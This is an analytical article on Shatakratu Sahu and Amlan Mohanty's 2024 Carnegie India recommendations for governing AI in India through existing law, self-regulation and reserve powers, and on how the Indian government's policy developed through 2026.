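# Shatakratu Sahu on AI regulation and a safety institute in India

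## Who Shatakratu Sahu is and how India governs AI

Shatakratu Sahu is an Indian lawyer and technology policy researcher. In 2024, while working at the think tank Carnegie India, Sahu wrote an essay and a long paper with Amlan Mohanty on how India should govern artificial intelligence. At the time, India had no single law covering AI across all sectors, like the European Union's AI Act, and Sahu and Mohanty advised against rushing to pass one. They wanted India to rely for the time being on existing laws and firms' own commitments, keep legal powers in reserve, and set up a national AI safety institute, a publicly backed body that tests AI systems, researches their risks and advises government.

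They gave this advice to a government whose position was unclear. Within about a year, it had told Parliament that it planned no AI law, published a blueprint for a new digital law that mentioned regulating high-risk AI, and ordered companies to ask permission before releasing certain models.

### Career and publications

Sahu earned a law degree at the West Bengal National University of Juridical Sciences in Kolkata. According to Carnegie India's profile page *Shatakratu Sahu*, he was then an associate at the law firm J. Sagar Associates, where he litigated commercial and regulatory disputes before the Supreme Court, the Delhi High Court and tribunals. He also advised an education start-up, KidsChaupal Infotech, on law and policy. At Carnegie India, the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he became a senior research analyst and senior program manager in the Technology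 and Society program, where his interests included content moderation and algorithmic accountability. Carnegie India now lists him as a former staff member.

Before he wrote about AI there, Sahu wrote a chapter on quantum computing with Arjun Kang Joseph for a collection on technology ties between India and the United States by Chaudhuri, Priyadarshini and colleagues (2022).

The AI publications all fall within twelve months. Mohanty and Sahu's *India's AI Strategy* (2024), a short essay published on 22 February, came out of discussions at the Global Technology Summit, which Carnegie India hosts with the Ministry of External Affairs. The main work is Mohanty and Sahu's *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), published on 21 November. It draws on several months of public and closed-door discussions and on interviews with seventeen senior officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and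 scholars, all kept anonymous. Sahu and Mohanty's *What's Next for U.S. AI Policy?* (2024), a December commentary on the incoming Trump administration, lists Sahu as first author. The only item under Sahu's name alone is *India's AI Regulation Journey* (2025), a video of 31 January in which he explains the November paper. The positions therefore belong to both authors jointly.

Mohanty is a technology lawyer. CIO Insider reported that he worked on public policy at Google from 2018 to 2022 and was later a non-resident fellow at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, in addition to his Carnegie India fellowship. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic appointed him its head of India policy and external affairs, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Names Sangeeta Bavi as Head of Digital Natives and Startups*.

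Four other Carnegie India essays from 2024 are easy to mistake for Sahu's because they came from the same program and Mohanty wrote or co-wrote three of them, but Sahu is not an author of any. Two are about compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Mohanty and Ranjan (2024), in *India's Compute Conundrum*, asked whether India should build as much compute as possible or make better use of less. Mohanty (2024) followed up in *Compute for India* after meetings with officials, founders and researchers. The other two are about safety institutes. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, urged the government to open a discussion on a national one. Rudra Chaudhuri (2024), then the director of Carnegie India, wrote in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* that India should avoid copying foreign institutes. The November paper also recommends an institute,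 but only in a few paragraphs, and most of the detailed thinking about what one might look like comes from these colleagues.

### Ministries, regulators and the IT Act

No single body governs AI in India. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) comes closest to being the lead body. It is responsible for technology regulation and for the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), the country's main law on online services.

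MeitY also promotes the industry. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore, or about $1.3 billion. (A crore is ten million.) The money covers compute, foundation models, datasets, skills, and work on safe and trustworthy AI. Nearly half of it, Rs 4,568 crore, was for compute, by Mohanty's account, with an initial aim of at least 10,000 graphics processing units. A division of the ministry implements the Mission, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead*. So the ministry most likely to write restrictions on AI is also trying to build a domestic AI industry, which gives it a reason to prefer light rules regardless of their merits.

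The IT Act was designed for websites and networks, and its categories are dated. Mohanty and Sahu describe how it sorts digital services into "intermediaries" and "publishers", with sub-categories of each. An intermediary, such as a social network, carries or hosts what other people put online. Section 79 of the Act protects it from liability for that material if it meets certain due diligence duties, which the government sets out in rules under the Act. A publisher selects or produces the material and is responsible for it.

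Chatbots don't fit this scheme well. Suppose a user asks one about a local politician and gets back a false and damaging story. The user wrote the question, but no outside person wrote the reply, so the company looks less like a host than a social network would. Yet nobody at the company chose or even saw the reply, as an editor would with an article. There may also be two companies, one that trained the model and another that built the app on top of it, and the Act gives little help in dividing the duties between them. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the old definitions were "being stretched too thin". This matters to their whole position because they propose to rely on existing law, which therefore has to identify who is responsible. They call for an updated classification in both of their 2024 works on India.

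Much of the change has come through the rules under the Act, which ministers can amend without passing a new statute. The 2021 version extended the rules beyond intermediaries to digital news publishers and providers of curated online content. Lawfare reported at least seventeen petitions against it in the constitutional courts, with Facebook and WhatsApp among the petitioners. MeitY has continued to amend the rules and proposed further changes in March 2026. Lakra (2026), in *Decoding the Amendments to India's IT Rules*, criticised these proposals for extending executive control over speech.

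Besides MeitY, India has sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises banks and other lenders, and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India. By 2024 both had begun to set out the risks of AI in their own fields, but Mohanty and Sahu were generally unimpressed by the quality of official risk analysis. They noted that the telecoms regulator had listed a few dangers, such as poor data and biased algorithms, and then gone straight to principles for regulation. A draft framework from the government's Telecom Engineering Centre dealt only with fairness. The Competition Commission of India was studying the AI market, and they considered this a better model because it might show where the market was failing.

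Other offices handled coordination. The government had asked the Principal Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and cabinet, to consult the ministries and offer strategic guidance on AI regulation. A sub-committee convened by MeitY had drafted a report for the adviser, but the report was still unpublished when the November paper came out. Mohanty and Sahu also expected the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat to have great influence, because both can give direction across departments.

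### A year of mixed signals

In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI in the country". Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, a proposed law for the digital sector, and the blueprint expressly mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems.

The two can be reconciled. A blueprint commits a government to less than a bill does, and a government can decline to regulate the growth of a technology while still planning rules for its most dangerous uses. But a company reading both could not have learned much about the rules it would have to follow.

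India's statements abroad were similarly divided between promoting innovation and regulating AI. As host of the G20 in 2023, it endorsed a "pro-innovation governance approach" to AI. That November, at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, its ministerial representative said that innovation should not get ahead of regulation, and India signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. At home, the pressing problem was deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings of real people, and the government responded with a series of advisories and legal threats. In their February 2024 essay, Mohanty and Sahu wrote that the problem had persisted despite these measures and that India did not appear to have a coherent strategy for regulating AI. They suggested that the government issue technical guidance on applying the responsible AI principles it had published in 2021, so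 that firms would have a general standard to follow rather than a new government response to each deepfake of a public figure.

The next month, the government issued another, far more drastic advisory. Effective immediately, companies had to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India, and they had to take steps against algorithmic discrimination and the spread of deepfakes. The advisory surprised the industry and drew sharp criticism, and the government withdrew it and issued a new one, which was still in force in November.

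Mohanty and Sahu argue in the November paper that the government kept changing course because it had no single view. They report that MeitY favoured a "light touch" but others in government did not. A member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had published a report that treated AI as a complex adaptive system in need of "proactive regulatory intervention", and an official who helped to frame AI policy complained to them that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. One official suggested that the March advisory resulted from another agency's influence and had not been MeitY's idea.

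The general explanation is plausible, and some of it rests on public documents. The story about the advisory is weaker because it comes from one unnamed official, the paper does not identify the other agency, and after so much criticism anyone sympathetic to MeitY had a motive to blame someone else. Chaudhuri offers some support for the general explanation. People in industry and government complained to him about a crowded field of ministries with "their own views on AI regulation", and some feared that a safety institute would be one more office to deal with. But Chaudhuri and the two authors were colleagues who moved in the same policy circles, so his account is not really independent confirmation.

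Some of the uncertainty came from outside India. According to Sahu and Mohanty, India had looked to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a model for its own framework. The order required federal agencies to report on their use of AI, among other things. Trump had promised to repeal it, and Sahu and Mohanty thought its repeal might lead India to reconsider.

### Three ways to regulate

Much of the Indian debate depends on three terms that people do not always use consistently. The definitions here come from the November paper.

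**Self-regulation** means that firms in an industry agree to follow rules or principles of their own. The best-known case in AI is the set of voluntary commitments that leading American companies made under Biden, which included testing the security of systems before release. In their December commentary, Sahu and Mohanty noted that compliance across the industry had been partial. They expected companies to keep testing their models whatever Trump did, because testing was good business as well as good policy. But they thought deregulation would reduce the pressure on companies to be open about their governance or to let third parties audit their systems.

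Under **co-regulation**, the government plays a larger role, working with industry to develop, recognise, endorse or implement standards. For example, firms may help write a code of practice that a public authority backs. The line between co-regulation and self-regulation is blurred in India, where many "self-regulatory organisations" work under strict official oversight. Mohanty and Sahu list this confusion among the reasons Indian co-regulation has gone badly.

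**Binding regulation** has legal force. The standard example is the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and places heavy requirements on high-risk systems.

The authors took a rough comparison of regulatory approaches from a Stanford Cyber Policy Center report. Self-regulation is flexible and uses the industry's knowledge, but it offers little accountability and is hard to enforce. Co-regulation lets companies and regulators adjust the rules as they go, but it too often lacks the enforcement needed to correct market failures. Binding rules provide clear accountability and government oversight, but they risk bureaucratic delay and officials regulating what they do not understand well. How much each drawback matters depends on how competent a country's regulators are and how far it can trust its companies, so the comparison alone cannot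 determine which approach a country should choose.

Countries can also combine the three, and several had done so by late 2024. The EU's binding Act left room for co-regulation. Britain relied on broad principles, but its sector regulators could make binding rules. Singapore kept to voluntary frameworks. China had adopted binding rules for particular technologies, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI, but had no single law covering all AI. Australia, Brazil and Canada were still debating binding rules.

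India's March 2024 advisory is difficult to place on this scale. The government demanded immediate compliance, but Parliament had not passed the advisory as a law. It was also neither a voluntary commitment by companies nor a jointly written code.

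## The case against a comprehensive AI law for now

In November 2024 Mohanty and Sahu asked what the state of AI regulation in India was and what should happen next. To answer the first question, they relied mainly on seventeen interviews and months of discussions, but also used books, policy documents, academic papers and news reports. They kept the interviewees anonymous because these people were still working on the policies they discussed. Mohanty and Sahu recommended that India rely on self-regulation for at least "the next six to twelve months", while officials worked out which harms existing law failed to cover.

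### Agreement among insiders

The authors found that government, industry and civil society broadly agreed that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for now. These groups also broadly agreed that existing regulations could address many of the risks, though some risks might require new regulations. In their shared view, the government should encourage self-regulation at this stage, with additional rules to protect consumers, especially in high-risk uses of AI.

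The three groups disagreed about the nature and novelty of the risks, how far current laws could deal with them, whether self-regulation would be enough, and which binding rules India needed and when. Their agreement is therefore rather limited. Someone who thinks existing law covers 90% of AI harms and someone who thinks it covers 40% can both accept that it covers "many" of them, but they would want very different things from Parliament.

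No industry interviewee wanted a standalone AI law, and most of the activists and academics opposed a comprehensive one. But the lawyers were split into two camps, according to the paper, and one believed India needed a separate law for the unintended effects of AI. Carnegie India's description of the video in which Sahu explained the paper is less precise. It mentions broad agreement that India needs no "new AI-specific law" and omits "at least for now". A short statute on automated hiring would be AI-specific but not comprehensive, and the November paper does not rule one out.

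Seventeen interviews can show what people close to AI policy thought in 2024, but not whether India needed a law. The authors do not explain how they chose the interviewees or how many came from each group, and the executives among them had an obvious interest in the answer. One scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies. However, the authors present this part of the paper as an account of sentiment, and they base their recommendation on separate arguments about the risks of AI, the cost of rules and the limits of the Indian state.

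### Five risks and three responses

In their February essay Mohanty and Sahu had criticised the government's ad hoc responses to deepfakes and called for a risk-based taxonomy. The November paper contains a first attempt. From a longer list of thirteen risks, the authors pick out five categories that they consider most relevant to regulators:

- Malicious use, where people create or spread harmful AI-generated content that violates legal rights or threatens public order.
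- Algorithmic discrimination, where a system trained on unreliable or unrepresentative data costs people money or opportunities.
- Transparency failures, where people cannot find out how a system reached a decision about them or whose data trained it.
- Systemic risk, where critical sectors such as finance and healthcare depend on so few AI systems that one failure could spread widely.
- Loss of control, where autonomous systems operate without enough human oversight and endanger public safety or national security.

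Officials would then sort particular risks by the response they need. A risk needs no new rule if there is no evidence of consumer harm or other market failure, if it is not pressing, or if existing law already covers it, as with misleading advertisements for AI products. New rules are also unnecessary where industrial policy can handle the problem, for example by retraining workers who lose their jobs. If the law is broadly adequate but unclear about whom it covers, a clarification or targeted amendment should be enough. The government should consider new rules where a market failure remains and consumers need protection.

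Mohanty and Sahu want ministers to tie every proposed intervention to a specific market failure. They complain that the IT minister proposed to intervene in contracts between creators and publishers under a "new AI law" without making clear why the state should be involved. This requirement is useful for rules on companies, but it is poorly suited to the state's own use of AI. The paper's example of loss of control is a Spanish police algorithm that rated a woman as safe before her husband killed her, which was not a market failure. One activist told them that the Indian government's use of AI required "immediate intervention", and called for a review of procurement guidelines and of facial recognition in public services. The roadmap contains no specific rule on either, and voluntary commitments by companies would not bind a police force. Mohanty and Sahu also say that regulation can enforce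 principles such as fairness and accountability through legal rights. Such rights could cover the police, but the sorting test is worded mostly in terms of markets and consumers.

### A deepfake and a job application

Suppose a fraudster circulates a fake video in which a well-known actor recommends an investment scheme. Mohanty and Sahu list the provisions that would apply. Section 66D of the IT Act and section 319 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, cover cheating by impersonation. Section 356 of the code covers harm to the actor's reputation. If the video were obscene, sections 67A and 67B of the IT Act would also apply. A social network that carried the video could lose its protection under section 79 of the IT Act if it neglected its due diligence duties.

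The law applies to the fraudster and sometimes the platform, but the legal position of the company whose model generated the video is much less clear. The authors therefore put deepfakes among the risks that need clarification or a targeted amendment. Indian courts had by then heard only a handful of cases on modern AI, mostly about the likeness of public figures, and judges seemed content to apply existing provisions.

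That result is sensible as legal doctrine. But a victim also needs the police to find the fraudster and a platform to act quickly, and a list of offences doesn't show how often either happens. Mohanty and Sahu themselves report that interviewees described Indian enforcement as ineffective or inconsistent.

It is harder to say which existing law covers a hiring decision. A company might rank applicants with software that marks down a disabled woman because of a gap in her employment history. The authors list four statutes for discrimination of this kind: the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, the Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, the Code on Wages, and a 1989 Act against atrocities towards Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with special protection in Indian law. The first is the obvious one for her case. The list would be less useful to an applicant marked down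 for her home town. Either woman would first have to learn that software had ranked her, and then obtain enough information to prove why it ranked her low.

Mohanty and Sahu seem to recognise the problem, because elsewhere they use rights against algorithmic discrimination as an example of where India needs new regulation. They also suggest transparency duties, a right to object to automated decisions and a right to compensation when someone misuses AI. They therefore treat the same case both as a harm that existing law can address and as a reason for new law. These positions are compatible if existing statutes make the discrimination unlawful and new ones would help the applicant discover it, but they do not explain this. They say that a full analysis of the relevant laws was beyond the scope of the paper and recommend that the government conduct one. This leaves a serious gap in the argument,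 because they advise India to rely on its existing laws before anyone has checked how well those laws work for AI.

### Choosing self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation gave the authors four main reasons. Official bodies, including NITI Aayog and the Indian Council of Medical Research, had already proposed it. Companies had commercial reasons to comply, such as winning procurement contracts. Voluntary commitments could exist alongside other kinds of regulation. And India had used self-regulation successfully in digital advertising.

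The commercial argument for self-regulation is weaker than it looks. One interviewee said that for startups, self-regulatory frameworks are "low-effort promises" that signal seriousness to the market, but buyers have little reason to believe a promise that takes so little effort to make. Another expert said self-regulation "doesn't do much to separate good actors from bad actors", and some executives pointed to a recent failure of industry efforts to adopt guidelines for generative AI.

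Many of the experts thought India urgently needed co-regulation, and that it might be the best way to deal with high-risk uses, where some government oversight is necessary. Mohanty and Sahu advised against it for AI until it had worked in other fields. They cited the confusion over what counts as self-regulation, officials' unwillingness to give up authority, and co-regulatory bodies with poor governance, little financial independence and conflicts of interest. The government had also turned down several proposals from the online gaming industry, which left a regulatory vacuum.

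The authors do not hold self-regulation to the same standard. Conflicts of interest are at least as serious when companies supervise themselves, and the voluntary guidelines for generative AI failed. They answer that self-regulation is a starting point, which costs the state less and gives regulators time to learn from companies and establish basic norms before adding other compliance measures.

In a 2025 paper written without Sahu for the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, Mohanty gave the government a larger role. He wanted it to initiate voluntary codes, help draft them, settle disputes between companies and endorse the result. He also suggested making adherence a condition of some public contracts. Much of this would count as co-regulation under the joint paper's definition, but Mohanty still classed it as self-regulation because firms could decline to join and no court could enforce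 the codes. He disclosed that he consulted for organisations that could benefit from the paper's findings.

### What a law would cost

Mohanty and Sahu admit that nobody had estimated what a model AI law would cost an Indian business. For comparison, they cite an estimate, which they attribute to the European Commission, of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion for complying with the EU's AI Act. They add that this is a small fraction of the EU's economic output, which they put at $16.6 trillion. Even the upper estimate is about 0.02 percent of that output.

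The attribution is wrong, and the correct one weakens their case. The figure comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), outside contractors who wrote the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* for the European Commission. They estimated it for the global AI industry in 2025, assuming that the requirements would apply to 10 percent of AI systems. The Commission's own *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gave a far lower estimate of €100 million to €500 million by 2025. Both estimates date from April 2021, when the Act was still a proposal.

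The totals also don't show what a single company might pay. Renda and colleagues assumed that an average AI product costs €170,000 to develop and estimated that compliance would add up to €29,277 a year, or about 17 percent of the development cost. A company without a quality management system, the internal procedures for checking its products, might spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. These are large sums for a startup. But the requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and companies that already follow good practice would pay less, as CEPS, the think tank that led the study, pointed out in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). CEPS was correcting another organisation that had used its numbers to estimate a cost of more than €30 billion.

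Working from its lower estimate, the European Commission preferred binding requirements for high-risk AI and voluntary codes for everything else. Indian companies told Mohanty and Sahu they wanted something fairly similar, with self-regulation in general and tailored rules for high-risk uses. The disagreement is largely about whether to put those rules into one statute and how soon.

The authors also describe burdens that are harder to measure. Some executives spoke of "psychological costs" and gave the example of the Apprentices Act, 1961, which gives officials wide discretion to impose fines. Companies were also preparing for a new data protection law, and AI rules would add to that burden. But the authors acknowledge that timely rules can help business. Some people credit the IT Act with helping Indian e-commerce grow.

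The authors also warn of the cost of missing out on AI. They cite a government forecast that AI would add nearly $500 billion to India's GDP by 2025, and a report commissioned by Google that put the value of AI adoption at Rs 33.8 lakh crore (Rs 33.8 trillion) or more by 2030. These forecasts are a poor guide to the cost of a law, because they estimate what AI as a whole might be worth and a law would put only part of that at risk. The paper does not estimate how large that part would be.

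A better argument is that the state may lack the capacity to run a new law. Interviewees said that the government lacked technical expertise and investigative powers, failed to issue clear and timely guidance, enforced rules inconsistently and gave people poor means of redress. The EU's later trouble preparing for its own AI Act also suggests that India had reason to be cautious. In its 2025 proposal to simplify the Act, the European Commission warned that missing standards and delays in naming national authorities could significantly raise compliance costs. However, weak enforcement also undermines the existing laws that Mohanty and Sahu want India to rely on. To address this, they recommend an AI safety institute to provide expertise, and either more resources for MeitY or a new regulator to handle enforcement.

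### The roadmap and its reserve powers

Mohanty and Sahu end with seven steps for the government:

1. Study what AI can do and how it affects each sector, through reports by agencies and market studies.
2. Classify the risks on evidence of harm, with a committee of ministries or a parliamentary committee coordinating the work.
3. Identify the gaps in existing laws, with the help of the Department of Legal Affairs and the consumer affairs ministry.
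4. Encourage companies to make voluntary commitments on safety testing, misinformation, privacy and security, and industry bodies to write codes for their own sectors.
5. Introduce legal powers that allow the government to act quickly against market failures, now or in the future.
6. Let sector regulators lead in their own fields, while MeitY sets baseline requirements and the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat coordinates.
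7. Consult a wider range of experts on issues such as bias, security and copyright.

The fifth step would change the law most. The government could specify which companies in the AI supply chain a rule applies to. If there were evidence of market failure, it could also give citizens new rights or impose duties on "any class of entities", such as testing their systems, submitting to audits or keeping humans in charge.

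Powers this broad would need legislation, which is awkward for the case against a comprehensive AI law but doesn't contradict it. The authors oppose a single statute covering all of AI, and an amendment to the IT Act could be much shorter. They note that MeitY was considering amendments because these would take less time than a Digital India Act.

However, a short amendment would leave most decisions to ministers. The government that issued the March 2024 advisory would gain a standing power over any class of company. As a safeguard, the authors would require evidence of market failure, but they do not say who would judge it. An independent regulator might do so, and they mention a new regulator as one option for enforcement. They also suggest that MeitY could be both policymaker and regulator, which would let the ministry decide when its own powers applied.

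The timetable is vague as well. Mohanty and Sahu do not say when Parliament should grant the powers, although companies have less reason to keep voluntary promises if the government has no powers to fall back on. They also do not explain why they chose a period of six to twelve months. They may have taken it from a legal expert who had suggested the same period for testing existing laws against AI cases. The twelve months ended in November 2025, the month in which MeitY published the non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). They had set no test for deciding whether self-regulation had worked by then.

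### Harms that have not happened yet

Mohanty and Sahu would have the government wait for evidence of harm before it creates new rights or duties. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of risk, which they take from a report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and so concerns the future. One legal expert told them that regulation should be "risk-based, not harm-based because the harm has already occurred".

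They answer that officials need evidence of past harm to measure and anticipate future risk. This works well for common harms. If researchers find that hiring software often rejects qualified disabled applicants, they can reasonably expect it to keep doing so. But the past is a poor guide to rare disasters. An event with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 90 percent chance of not happening in a decade, so officials would learn very little from ten quiet years. The authors' list of thirteen risks includes the misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but their sorting test has no exception for cases in which the first evidence might be a catastrophe.

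Mohanty made something like an exception in the 2025 paper, writing that AI-related threats from these weapons would probably require binding rules. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, might need no regulation yet because the risks were unclear and there was "no tangible evidence of harm". The first judgement fills much of the gap in the argument, since it allows severity to justify a rule before a disaster. The second again makes past harm a condition for regulation. Mohanty's remark that the risks are unclear suggests a better reason for treating the two differently, which is that people already know what a chemical weapon does but understand the dangers of superintelligence less well.

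The joint paper contains a similar tension. Loss of control is one of its five priority categories, but the authors give an existential threat from artificial general intelligence as an example of a risk with no pressing need for regulation. The Spanish police case suggests they would reconcile these positions by using "loss of control" to mean, at least in part, excessive reliance on systems already in use. But their definition also covers the development of autonomous systems and threats to national security. They would let the government impose obligations that include a duty to keep humans in charge, which could apply to a police algorithm and to a far more capable system.

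In February Mohanty and Sahu had written that India's light-touch approach would appeal to developing countries that did not want the rich world's "obsession" with existential risk to hold them back. That wish explains why such countries might give the risk a low priority, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small or distant. If the case for waiting is that the need for a comprehensive law is not yet pressing, officials have to know what would make it pressing, and Mohanty and Sahu name no capability or incident that should change officials' minds.

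## What India did next and the case for a law

On 6 January 2025, less than seven weeks after Mohanty and Sahu's paper came out, MeitY published the draft report on AI governance that they had described as written but unpublished. In November 2023 the ministry had set up the sub-committee that wrote it, according to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group. The group welcomed the report and hoped for more chances to comment. Storyboard18 reported that the sub-committee wanted a permanent committee of ministries to coordinate AI policy. MeitY first asked for comments by 27 January, but the consultation ran until 27 February, according to IndiaAI.

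Like Mohanty and Sahu, the sub-committee called for a "whole-of-government" approach. It can't have taken much from their paper, because it had a draft before they published. It may even have influenced them, since they had interviewed senior officials.

### The 2025 Guidelines and the roadmap

The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee to review them and write the final version, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025. Mohanty sat on this committee, but Sahu is not among its listed members.

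The committee reached much the same conclusions as the roadmap. It saw no need for a separate AI law "at this stage", and recommended voluntary measures, enforcement of existing laws by sector regulators, and targeted amendments where a review found gaps. It wanted a risk classification based on evidence of harm in India. It also agreed that the IT Act needed new categories for AI companies.

Some of the resemblance goes beyond shared opinions. The committee's list of main risks repeats the paper's five categories in the same order and adds national security. An annexure on foreign rules copies the paper's sentence about Canada's draft AI law word for word, and its sentence about the EU's AI Act differs only in spelling out an abbreviation. Whoever drafted the annexure almost certainly worked from the paper or from a text that both used. This is good evidence of where some background material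 came from, but much weaker evidence that the paper shaped the recommendations. The government had told Parliament in 2023 that it planned no AI law, so the committee could have reached the same conclusion without Mohanty and Sahu's work.

The committee, like the roadmap, favoured waiting, but it did not take up Mohanty and Sahu's idea that the government should hold legal powers in reserve, which were meant to make waiting safe. It expected regulators to make some voluntary measures mandatory "as the industry matures", and it advised them to avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless they were necessary. That advice would have ruled out most of the March 2024 advisory.

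The committee gave the state a larger role in self-regulation than the joint paper had. Companies that adopted voluntary safeguards might get access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some legal immunity, and the government might certify, rate or endorse them. This is closer to Mohanty's 2025 paper than to the one he wrote with Sahu, which had advised against co-regulation for the time being. The committee also suggested that MeitY publish a schedule for complying with its accountability measures "in the next 9-12 months". That period ended in November 2026, when the ministry was already preparing to consult on regulation.

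Progress is harder to find on the gap analysis, which matters most to the argument for relying on existing law. IndiaAI credited the first sub-committee with conducting one, but the drafting committee still called for a comprehensive review and described the need as urgent. It cited the law against prenatal sex selection as an example. An AI model that reads radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus, and the people who wrote that law did not anticipate such models. In April 2026 the government assigned another body to study "regulatory gaps".

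### The IT minister takes the chair

That body is the AI Governance and Economic Group. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described it as India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries.

Mohanty and Sahu wanted the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat to coordinate, and the drafting committee preferred the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair. The government instead chose the IT minister as chair, according to MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), a memorandum of 13 April. The junior IT minister is vice chair and MeitY's secretary convenes the group. The scientific adviser is an ordinary member, the security council secretariat sends one representative, and the Prime Minister's Office has no listed seat.

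The drafting committee had also suggested seats for the home and foreign ministries and for regulators such as the Reserve Bank and the Competition Commission, but none of them is on the list. The list does include the chief economic adviser and the secretary for economic affairs, which fits the government's addition of "Economic" to the name.

A cabinet minister can get decisions out of other departments more easily than a scientific adviser can, so the group may well be more effective under a minister. It is also less independent, because MeitY runs the IndiaAI Mission and its minister now leads the body that should judge whether the ministry's light rules are working.

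The group's tasks reflect the same priorities. It has to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to whether India has the data, skills, legal frameworks and capacity to help workers adjust. Mohanty and Sahu had asked for a classification based on harm rather than readiness. A system for scoring welfare applicants could be ready to deploy and still treat people unfairly. The group must also assess AI's effects on jobs in advance and plan for them, which goes further than the paper's brief mention of retraining.

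MeitY's secretary also chairs the Technology and Policy Expert Committee that advises the group. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026) lists two professors and representatives of three industry associations, but no member from civil society. The roadmap's last step was to consult a wider range of experts, and on this evidence India has only partly done so.

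### Deepfake rules and a stalled copyright review

In February 2026 the government amended the IT rules of 2021 to cover AI-generated content. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) summarises the changes. The rules now define synthetic content as AI-created or altered material that appears real or authentic. They exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Platforms such as X and Instagram must take down synthetic content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. The government has also proposed that clear labels stay on screen for as long as a synthetic image or video does.

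The amendment takes the targeted form that Mohanty and Sahu favoured for deepfakes. The government changed rules under an existing Act to address one problem, and it exempted harmless uses. Intervening is also easy to justify in their terms, since a platform can profit from a fake video while the person in it bears the harm.

The substance of the rule fits their recommendations less well. They had asked regulators to clarify who is liable and when, but the takedown duty falls on the platform and leaves unsettled the position of the company whose model made the video. The three-hour deadline also gives a platform little time to question an order it doubts, so the safest course will usually be to delete. That makes the rule a threat to people whose satire an official dislikes, though three hours may still seem long to someone whose face is in a pornographic fake.

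The order of events was also odd. The drafting committee had wanted the new coordinating group to review the rules on identifying AI-generated content and recommend legal measures if necessary, but MeitY amended the rules about two months before the group existed.

Work on copyright has moved more slowly. A separate government committee, appointed in April 2025, is studying whether companies may train models on copyrighted works. It completed a first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. By October 2026 it had not prepared one, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Two cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that a ministry can make targeted amendments to rules it controls faster than Parliament can amend an Act when powerful industries want opposite changes.

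### The government turns towards a law

When the *India AI Governance Guidelines* came out, S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, said that India had "consciously chosen not to lead with regulation" (quoted in Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025, *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines*). In February 2026, the government's summary of the Guidelines still listed new laws among its long-term actions.

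About five months later, on 3 July, Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He thought existing law had been adequate for the first concerns about deepfakes and synthetic content, but that more might now be necessary. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said in June that the current IT law long predated the rapid rise of AI and that India might need a new framework. In The Pioneer's account of both statements, neither man named a harm that existing law had failed to cover, which is the evidence Mohanty and Sahu would have asked for.

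On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, mainly on safety and deepfakes but also covering skills. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes him calling for a "techno-legal solution", an official term for building legal requirements into the technology itself. He also said legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks.

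If EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) is accurate, he went further at the NDTV World Summit on 23 October and said that the risks of AI now warrant a law. The Malayalam daily Mathrubhumi also reported the next day that consultations on legislation would begin within weeks.

The paper missed its deadline. Four weeks later, on 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

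Mohanty and Sahu opposed only a comprehensive law, and only for now, so none of this yet amounts to rejecting their advice. "A separate legislation" could mean a statute covering all of AI or a short one on deepfakes and the duties of model developers. The short one would fit easily within their roadmap.

### The case for a law

Supporters of a law can cite the government's own February summary, which acknowledged that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that it was unclear how to divide liability among developers, deployers and users. The rewards on offer, such as certificates and sandboxes, appeal to companies that want official approval. A firm selling a cheap, carelessly made hiring tool most needs supervision but may not care about a certificate. Mohanty and Sahu quote Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, as saying that no industry has ever "successfully regulated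 itself entirely". Microsoft had its own interest in the laws it was seeking on the most capable foundation models, since it could afford to comply more easily than most companies, but that doesn't make Smith's observation false.

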